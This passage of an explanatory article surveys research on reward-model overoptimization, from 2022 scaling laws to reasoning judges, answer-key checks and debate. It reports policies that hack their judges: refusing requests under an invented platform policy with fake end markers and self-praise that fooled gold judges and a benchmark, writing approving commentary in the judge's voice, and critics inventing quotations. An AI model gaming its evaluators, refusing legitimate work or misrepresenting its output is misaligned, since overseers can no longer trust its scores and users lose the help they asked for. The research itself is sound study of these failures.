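With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, where the KL divergence is about 20 nats. The gain there is 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 standard deviations of the gold score. At 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started. The table adds a more robust judge, with a smaller $\beta$, and gives the same calculations for best-of-n.

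| Method | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | KL at peak (nats) | Gold gain at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 |

Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter raises the reinforcement-learning peak by about 70% and moves it to five times the KL. In the last row, reaching the peak would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so an experimenter would never see the decline. The judge would still have flaws that a stronger optimizer could exploit.

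In the real fits, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the judge got larger. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $\alpha$ worked for judges of every size. The formula therefore gives every judge's policy the same gain at one nat, where $\log d = 0$. A larger judge helps later, because the policy can move further from its starting point before the gold score starts to fall.

The OpenAI researchers also asked what kind of error each coefficient reflects. Suppose the judge's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Answers that score $x$ above average with the judge are then, on average, better than usual under the gold model by

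$$x \cdot \frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Random error of this kind shrinks the gain and lowers $\alpha$, but never makes the gold score fall as the judge's score rises. The researchers attribute the fall, and so most of $\beta$, to exploitable errors on answers unlike any the judge saw in training. For example, a judge may have learned to prefer longer answers from examples in which the longer answers were better, and a policy can then write answers far longer than those.

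### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, every judge improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it a lot.

The researchers compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same judge. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the judge sooner. The larger policy started out better and had less to gain. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a later experiment on creative writing suggests otherwise.

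Adding a KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as ending the run earlier would have. At a given distance from that point, the penalty raised the judge's score but left the gold score unchanged. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Their formula also gives a prediction for replacing the judge during training. Suppose a developer divides a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a fresh judge on new answers before each one. If distances add up and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is

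$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k$$

Fresh judges add $\beta d\log k$ by repeatedly undoing the damage that $\beta$ describes, but they don't help with the random noise reflected in $\alpha$. The researchers did not run this experiment, and the formula must fail for very short stages.

Two of the limits they named turned out to matter. Their experiments left out the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. They also did not expect their policies to be able to manipulate a judge, and warned that the laws might not hold for policies that could.

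### The same curve without a separate judge

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains the policy from labeled pairs by making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to the starting policy. The log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and under the starting policy, multiplied by a constant, acts as an implicit reward, so the policy is in effect its own judge.

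Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 stood in for the truth by comparing each summary with a human-written one. As $d$ grew, the models' win rates rose and then fell, following the curve $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than the logarithmic form.

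Runs that allowed a large KL divergence often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. Smaller models also relied more on length, a simple feature that separates preferred from rejected summaries. Since the policy and the implicit judge are the same network here, the experiment can't separate the effect of a weak judge from that of a weak policy.

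### Averaging several judges

A developer who can't afford a larger judge can train several small ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, judges of 7 million to 1.3 billion and a policy of 1.4 billion. In many runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels, since human annotators disagree about that often. Each ensemble had five judges, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

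$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{uncertain}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_i)$$

Suppose a sound answer gets 1.2 from all five judges, while a trick answer gets 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 because one judge overrates it. The mean score is higher for the trick answer, 1.4 to 1.2. The worst-case score is higher for the sound answer, 1.2 to 0.9. The uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is also higher for the sound answer, 1.2 to 1.08, because the judges disagree about the trick answer.

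In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, optimizing the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score caused no overoptimization. Optimizing the mean score still caused it when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the two conservative scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single judge needed a penalty twenty times larger, which also limited real improvement. Using an ensemble gave a further benefit beyond that of using larger judges.

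An ensemble protects against a trick that fools only some of its members, but if a trick fools all five, they agree and the score stays high. Coste and colleagues' judges differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors, which may be why PPO still found some to exploit.

### How much more data buys

The 2022 researchers found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, an MIT study from September 2026, proposes one. In its mathematical model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method of learning from the comparisons can achieve a gain larger than

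$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt at hand. The reasoning behind the data limit is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and say nothing about any others. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. Even labels that identified the best answer perfectly could therefore add no more than that.

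The MIT researchers then tested the predicted dependence on data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each judge on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, and used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest judge, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to $\sqrt{\log M}$ to tell which is right from this judge alone. For the larger judges, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better when the labels had no noise. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels.

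Either way, returns to data diminish very quickly. When the number of comparisons $M$ grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%. Under the model, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. That figure is not a suitable KL limit for reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. The MIT experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and trained no policies.

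The fit is smooth from 600 comparisons upward, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp threshold that the OpenAI researchers saw near 2,000. They had noted that other internal results contradicted part of that finding. Better pretrained judges may also need fewer examples before they start to improve.

### Judges that reason, on creative writing

Judges that write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning at length, have partly replaced reward models that output only a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared verdicts written with and without prior reasoning on short stories. They fine-tuned a gold model of 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labeled data for training judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.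 The judges that answered immediately learned by imitating the gold verdicts, while those that reasoned first learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the gold verdict.

The researchers trained each policy with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge labels them. They rated snapshots of each policy on the Elo scale used in chess, based on the gold model's comparisons. A 400-point lead means winning ten comparisons for every one lost.

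Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with answer-only judges, the peak gold rating was 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an 8-billion one and 1719 with a 14-billion one. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

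The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet the answer-only judges produced policies that peaked higher in seven of eight matched comparisons, by an average of 126 points, which is equivalent to winning about 67% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight, though these intervals don't account for variation between repeated training runs.

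Overoptimization appeared here too. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating under that judge rose from 1808 to 1971, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. With that gap, the gold model would prefer the step-320 policy's stories to the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time. Larger policies also peaked sooner under reasoning judges. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and the one with 4 billion around step 320, while the smaller ones were still near their best when the recorded runs ended. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2022 result on policy size, which measured distance in KL rather than steps. A developer who trains a larger policy for the usual number of steps may still go past the peak.

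In these experiments, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy raised the peak gold rating, from 357 at a penalty strength of 0.1 to 1122 at 0.002. If a penalty works like early stopping, one would expect this from runs that had not yet reached their peak.

The rankings depend on how reliable the gold model is. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with an answer-only judge began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had another, much larger model compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage that the gold model found for answer-only judges. The gold model was itself an answer-only judge from the same model family as all the others, so some of that advantage may come from shared preferences.

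### Reasoning judges with a reasoning gold model

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale had already reached the opposite ranking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model whose written reasoning researchers can read. It scored answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, a different family from the gold judge.

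The non-reasoning judges learned to output the gold score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and score, then trained with GRPO, which mainly taught them to finish their output in the right format. Each judge scored the answers of three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 separate prompts.

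Training with non-reasoning judges repeated the pattern of 2022. Most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. A larger judge generally delayed the collapse and raised the peak, but every policy showed severe hacking by the end, even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Liu and colleagues tried four KL penalties with that judge, from 0.001 to 0.1, and none prevented severe hacking.

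They also had the gold judge write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the largest non-reasoning judge, both when training the judge and when training policies on it. The rubrics improved the judge's agreement with the gold judge. The policies hacked it anyway. (Experiments that use rubrics as the reward itself have a different design, with outside panels of judges as the check.)

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training reward again approached the maximum, but the gold score kept rising. It rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning can't take this shape, because its slope always decreases as $d$ grows. If $d$ grew roughly in step with training, as it did in 2022, something new happened partway through the run.

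The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers does not explain the difference. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 100 is perfect).

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning | imitation, then GRPO | 85.94 | high |
| 4B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.10 | collapsed |
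| 8B, reasoning | imitation, then GRPO | 89.34 | high |
| 8B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.99 | collapsed |
| 14B, non-reasoning | imitation of scores | 87.82 | collapsed |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | imitation of scores | 89.72 | collapsed |

The two 4B judges scored less than one point apart but led to opposite outcomes, and the judge with the highest agreement in the table was among those that failed. Test scores would therefore have been a poor guide to training results in this experiment, though that may not hold in general. The successful judges, unlike the others, had learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

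### Faster rewards from weaker judges

Liu and colleagues also varied how much a judge reasons. They ran the gold judge at low, medium and high effort and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each setting.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement with gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 |

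Training reward rose faster under the low-effort judge than under the medium-effort one, and the low-effort judge's policies showed more severe hacking. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge reached higher gold scores than those trained with the low-effort judge, but on average scored lower than those trained with the high-effort judge.

The 1.7B judges showed the same association. Rewards rose faster with the non-reasoning judge, and the gold score then dropped very low. With the reasoning judge, the gold score peaked higher and fell less. Scores from an untrained 4B reasoning judge also rose quickly, while the gold score barely improved.

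These runs are the most direct evidence in this group of experiments that a weaker judge's reward rises faster. Scores ran from 0 to 9, so unlike in the 2022 experiments, the reward had a ceiling. Nearly every run eventually reached it, whether the judge was weak or strong, but the runs differed in how long they took and in how the gold judge rated the result. The low-effort judge was also less accurate overall, so the experiment doesn't show whether its short reasoning or its larger number of errors made it easier to exploit.

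### How the best policies won over the gold judge

Liu and colleagues read the answers from a policy with a high gold score and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, trained for 1,100 steps with the 4B reasoning judge. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing text. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and clearly explained. Next, it invented a policy that banned essays, pieces with a word count and questions about habits to change, and it repeated many times that the request broke the rules.

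In its written reasoning, the gold judge accepted the invented policy as real and found nothing adversarial, and it gave the answer a 9. The researchers checked 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They had already instructed the judge to mark down answers crafted to win a high score, because early trials had produced some. They added further rules aimed at this exact trick, but the gold judge still missed it.

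The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline system. The policy, a small model that declined to write, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing portion, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. Among the standard entries, which were leading models of early 2025, only o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on the benchmark, so the trick's success there depended partly on the starting model.

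A related experiment used judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. A Llama policy trained on a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to o3 on both. Its answers included fake end-of-text markers, heavy self-praise and invented requirements presented as the user's own. GPT-4.1 then marked the competing answer down for not meeting those requirements.

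### What the gold score can establish

In the successful runs, the training judge's score and the gold score rose together, which is usually taken to mean that the policy is improving. But a person who wanted an essay on good habits would not have received one, so the true reward no longer tracked either score.

Gold models therefore give stronger evidence of failure than of success. When the gold score falls while the training reward rises, training has very likely gone wrong, because the policy is scoring worse with the model its judge was trained to imitate. This pattern has recurred with several gold models, training methods and tasks. When both scores rise, the policy may be improving, or it may be exploiting an error that the judge and the gold model share.

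Training a judge to imitate the gold judge more closely may make the two more likely to share errors. A crude copy makes errors that the gold judge doesn't, so the gold judge can detect tricks that exploit them. A close copy makes fewer such errors but may inherit the gold judge's own weaknesses, and a policy that finds one will score well with both judges. This conjecture would explain why imitating the gold judge's reasoning mattered so much. It can't be the whole explanation, because the trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which none of the judges had imitated. Some weaknesses seem to be common to many language models.

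The conjecture could also reconcile the two studies of reasoning judges, because in both, the judges that did best worked most like the gold model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge reasoned, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did best. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the gold model answered immediately, and judges that did the same usually did best. Their reasoning judges had learned through GRPO alone, which also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The studies also differed in their tasks and training methods, so a fair test would have a reasoning gold model, an answer-only gold model and people all grade the same set of policies.

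Larger judges raised the peak in every experiment that varied judge size, from 2022 onward, but each time a model measured the peak's height, so part of the increase could be approval that people would not share. Tasks with an answer key remove this particular doubt, because self-praise and invented rules can't change whether a final number is correct.

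## Experiments in maths and code where answers can be checked

In maths and programming, an experimenter can keep an answer key hidden from both the policy and the judge. A program checks each final answer against the key and counts the correct ones, but this count does not affect training. Comparing the count with the reward over the course of training shows whether the policy is getting more answers right or only getting the judge to accept more of them. A second run with the same settings, but with rewards based on the key instead of the judge, shows how much the policy could have learned.

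These tasks stand in for ones whose answers can't be checked, since a developer with an answer key would normally train on it. The key also covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as correct. And the program that reads the answers makes mistakes. Wang checked 300 answers that the program had marked wrong and the judge had accepted, all from runs in which the answer format had drifted. Of these, 17 were right. One ended with "240 oysters in 2 hours", where 240 was the correct answer, but the program read the 2 instead. Errors of this size matter when the differences between runs are small, but they can't produce the large gaps in these experiments.

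### More convincing answers

In the simplest version of the design, a model judges itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and judge their own answers without reference answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the models to prefer the answers they had accepted over those they had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a rigid answer format that left little room for reasoning. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its answers to the test problems, up from 72%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

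Zhou repeated the training using exact agreement with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy barely changed. So training on the judge's verdicts, rather than DPO alone, inflated the acceptance rate.

How large can the gap get? If a share $p$ of the answers is correct,

$$\text{share accepted} - p = (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR} - p\cdot\text{FNR} \le 1-p$$

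because the judge can at most accept every wrong answer and reject no correct one. At 20.9% accuracy the ceiling is 0.79, and the trained model reached 0.74. When Zhou let the same model reason step by step on a related set of problems, it started at 84% accuracy. The ceiling was then 0.16 and the gap 0.09. A policy that is usually right has few wrong answers for a judge to accept. The ceiling protects a policy only while its accuracy holds up, however, and Wang's experiments include several runs in which it did not.

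Zhou also gave the wrong answers to judges that were not used in training. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 65% of its own wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The share rose from 57% to 77% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge. When three judges from different families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The Llama judge's smaller rise suggests that only part of what the policy learned was specific to its own judge, and that the rest made its answers more plausible in general. The new false positives were on average shorter than the old ones, neatly laid out and arithmetically wrong.

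### A stronger policy and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues worked with far more capable models and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model early in its training, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stayed fixed. The researchers chose this pairing to imitate a developer who uses last year's model to train next year's.

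They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no quantities, here the judge's verdict and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. With $J$ for the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, as before, and $a$ for the share of answers accepted,

$$\text{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}$$

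Suppose a policy is right 70% of the time and its judge accepts 95% of correct answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of wrong answers, the average reward is 0.755 and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.69. If the policy learns to get 80% of its wrong answers accepted but is still right 70% of the time, the average reward rises to 0.905 and the MCC falls to 0.23.

The real runs followed this pattern. Over three runs with different random seeds, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy on held-out problems peaked and then declined. This is overoptimization, measured against an answer key instead of a gold model. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that every policy they trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to hack the judge.

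In one crude hack, the policy wrote commentary approving its own solution in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and nearly all of them did at 60%. The policy also learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself was the same throughout, so the change came from the answers it was reading.

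One transcript concerns a boss who puts nine numbered letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and by lunch has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the rest of the day. The policy assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and gets typed first, which leaves one order for each subset of letters 1 to 7, or 128 in all. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities, and the total is

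$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

The policy added below its solution that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic easy to follow, though this run had no critic. The judge repeated the argument step by step, including the false assumption, and accepted 128.

When the answer key supplied the reward, the policy earned much more reward on training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the judge supplied the reward. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the difference between the two cases. Skill at persuading the judge therefore carried over to new problems more readily than skill at maths did, which supports the idea that hacking spreads fast because one trick works on many prompts. This also means that held-out problems give no protection against hacking if the judge grades those too.

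### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a remedy, a method proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The same policy plays two roles under different instructions, writing a solution as the solver and then arguing against it as the critic. The judge reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward is again the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. Training in both roles updates the same parameters. After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer, so a misleading critic does no harm as long as the solver learns to solve problems.

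A critic can win by exposing a real mistake or by inventing one. Debate improves the reward only if the judge is easier to convince of real mistakes than invented ones. Then a trick that would fool the judge without a critic becomes risky to use, because the critic can win by pointing it out.

With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy plateaued instead of collapsing. The table gives peak accuracy on held-out problems.

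| Training reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.726 |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 0.747 |
| Answer key | 1 | 0.773 |

Debate recovered (0.747 − 0.726)/(0.773 − 0.726), or 45%, of the accuracy lost by training on the judge instead of the key, a modest gain of two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak really is higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. In practice, debate's plateau may matter more than its higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy is at its maximum, so the judge-only method would reach 0.726 only if training happened to stop at the right time, and stopping later would give lower accuracy.

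The comparison isn't entirely clean because the solver trained more slowly, which would delay hacking by itself. To keep the two-role training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. But the transcripts do show the critic helping. In one, the solver minimised an expression at a value the variables could never take, the critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against the solution. The late-stage solver also no longer wrote approving remarks in the judge's name, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

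None of the simpler remedies improved on the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper. Neither a critic that stayed fixed while the solver trained nor a version of debate that allowed draws gave any improvement.

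The researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers and deceive the judge. Accuracy started much lower, but training largely overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at a level similar to that of solvers with normal instructions. It was apparently easier to get the judge to accept a correct solution than a deliberately wrong one. Without a critic, the solver began hacking the judge once it had learned to ignore the instruction. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is a mild test, because an instruction is much easier to train away than a disposition instilled by earlier training.

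### Further weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues then removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Policies trained on this judge alone hacked it faster than others hacked the standard judge. Adding a critic helped, and a third turn, in which the solver rebuts the critic, helped more. With all three turns, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the standard judge. The third turn had not helped with the standard judge, which was already resisting hacking without it.

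In the three-turn runs, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's had in ordinary debate, but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast MCC falls may matter more for keeping accuracy than how high it is, and that a low MCC mainly slows learning. This fits the theory that random errors mostly slow learning as long as $J$ stays positive.

With the weakened judge, the solver's first answers improved, but the debates were less reassuring. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. In the rebuttal, the solver responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own.

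### A critic that hacks the judge

All of these debates had a word limit on the critique, ranging from 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the blog post. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that hacks the judge unless something restrains the players. A word limit restrains them, but some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

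Training produced the same nitpicking whether the critic was told to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against every solution. In a separate experiment, the critic trained on true labels and learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the true verdict, and the judge was at least partly responsible.

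In concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), hacking got worse under debate. Kenton and colleagues describe the set-up as similar to their own, with a solver and a critic training on maths under a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point to a difference in difficulty between the two experiments. Wells and colleagues' policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens to leave it something to learn. Kenton and colleagues' policy had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

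The solver's accuracy can rise even while the judge is being misled. A solver that hacks the judge raises the false-positive rate, and a critic that hacks it makes the judge reject correct answers. Suppose spurious objections push the judge's acceptance rate down to 30% for correct answers and 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but $J$ is still positive, at 0.2, so the solver keeps learning. Both studies found that debate can raise the solver's accuracy and that critics tend to exploit judges. Their results differ on whether the judge's verdicts get better or worse overall, and the limits on the critic probably explain part of the difference.

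### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Kenton and colleagues studied one policy and two strengths of one judge. Wang used much smaller models but many more combinations of policy and judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 33% and 61% on 200 held-out GSM8K problems before training. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang trained the policies with GRPO in twelve policy–judge pairings, for at least 150 steps, with two to four runs per pairing.

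Since the judges gave fractional scores, Wang set each one's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training, and then tracked the false-positive rate. Judges that start with more false positives have less room to get worse, so Wang's main measure is the fooled fraction,

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. It is 0 at the start and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the smallest Qwen2.5 judge and the smaller policy, the false-positive rate rose from 0.45 to 0.99, so $h$ is 0.54/0.55, or about 0.98. The table shows the seven pairs with the smaller policy. Onset here means the step at which $h$ reaches 0.3, and the plateau is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

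| Judge | AUC before training | Held-out answers accepted | Accuracy at step 150 (start: 0.33) | Onset | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 23 | 0.67 |
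| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 17 | 0.85 |

The contrast is clearest between the weakest and strongest Qwen judges. Under the 1.5B judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 68% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Under the 7B judge, accuracy ended where it had begun, but acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, so a developer who saw only the rewards would have preferred the run with the 1.5B judge.

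In the first run, the gap between acceptance and accuracy ended at 0.91. Zhou's ceiling, calculated from the accuracy before training, would have been 0.67. The gap exceeded it because the policy lost the ability to solve some problems it could solve before training, so good initial accuracy limits the gap less reliably than Zhou's runs suggest. The same happened with the larger policy under this judge. Its accuracy fell from 61% to 43%, and the judge ended up accepting 99% of its answers.

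None of the twelve pairs gained more than four percentage points in average held-out accuracy at any point in training, so the usual rise before the fall was either missing or too small to detect. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training did rise early on, mostly because the policy came to sample its most likely answers more consistently. To test whether the judges were the cause of the small gains, Wang trained both policies on the answer key. After 150 steps, the larger policy had gained 5.4 points on 500 problems, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller one had gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

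In this control, the same training recipe with rewards from the answer key produced no detectable improvement in the smaller policy, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge in the table is not evidence of harm. Its fall to 9% under the 1.5B judge does suggest that the weaker judge did harm, since accuracy under the answer key was still 32% at step 150. The larger policy could learn from the answer key, and even the 7B judge seems to have done it some harm. Its accuracy at step 150 was 61% under that judge and 65% under the key, though two runs with the key are too few to say how large the effect is.

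The wrong answers that fooled the judges mostly contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31. The 7B judge scored this solution at 0.82. Wang examined 220 such answers and found that the first error was in setting up the problem in 127 of them, for example leaving out a step, and in the arithmetic in 54. Some judges also accepted unfinished answers, but Wang saw none of the nonsense strings or trigger words that policies have found in other experiments.

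Wang tested whether the hacks carried over to a different judge, as Zhou's had. Wrong answers from policies trained against the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, while those from policies trained against the 3B and 7B judges fooled it to some extent. A stronger judge may force the policy to write errors that are harder for any judge to spot, while a weak judge accepts errors that a different judge can catch.

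### Judging code without running it

Programming allows a similar comparison, with unit tests in place of the answer key. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 374 short Python exercises with three tests each. In two of the runs, a judge that couldn't run code read each program and its tests and predicted which tests the program would pass. The researchers then measured the policy's true performance by running the tests on its programs for 90 other exercises. The scores below are essentially the average share of tests passed.

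| Source of training reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
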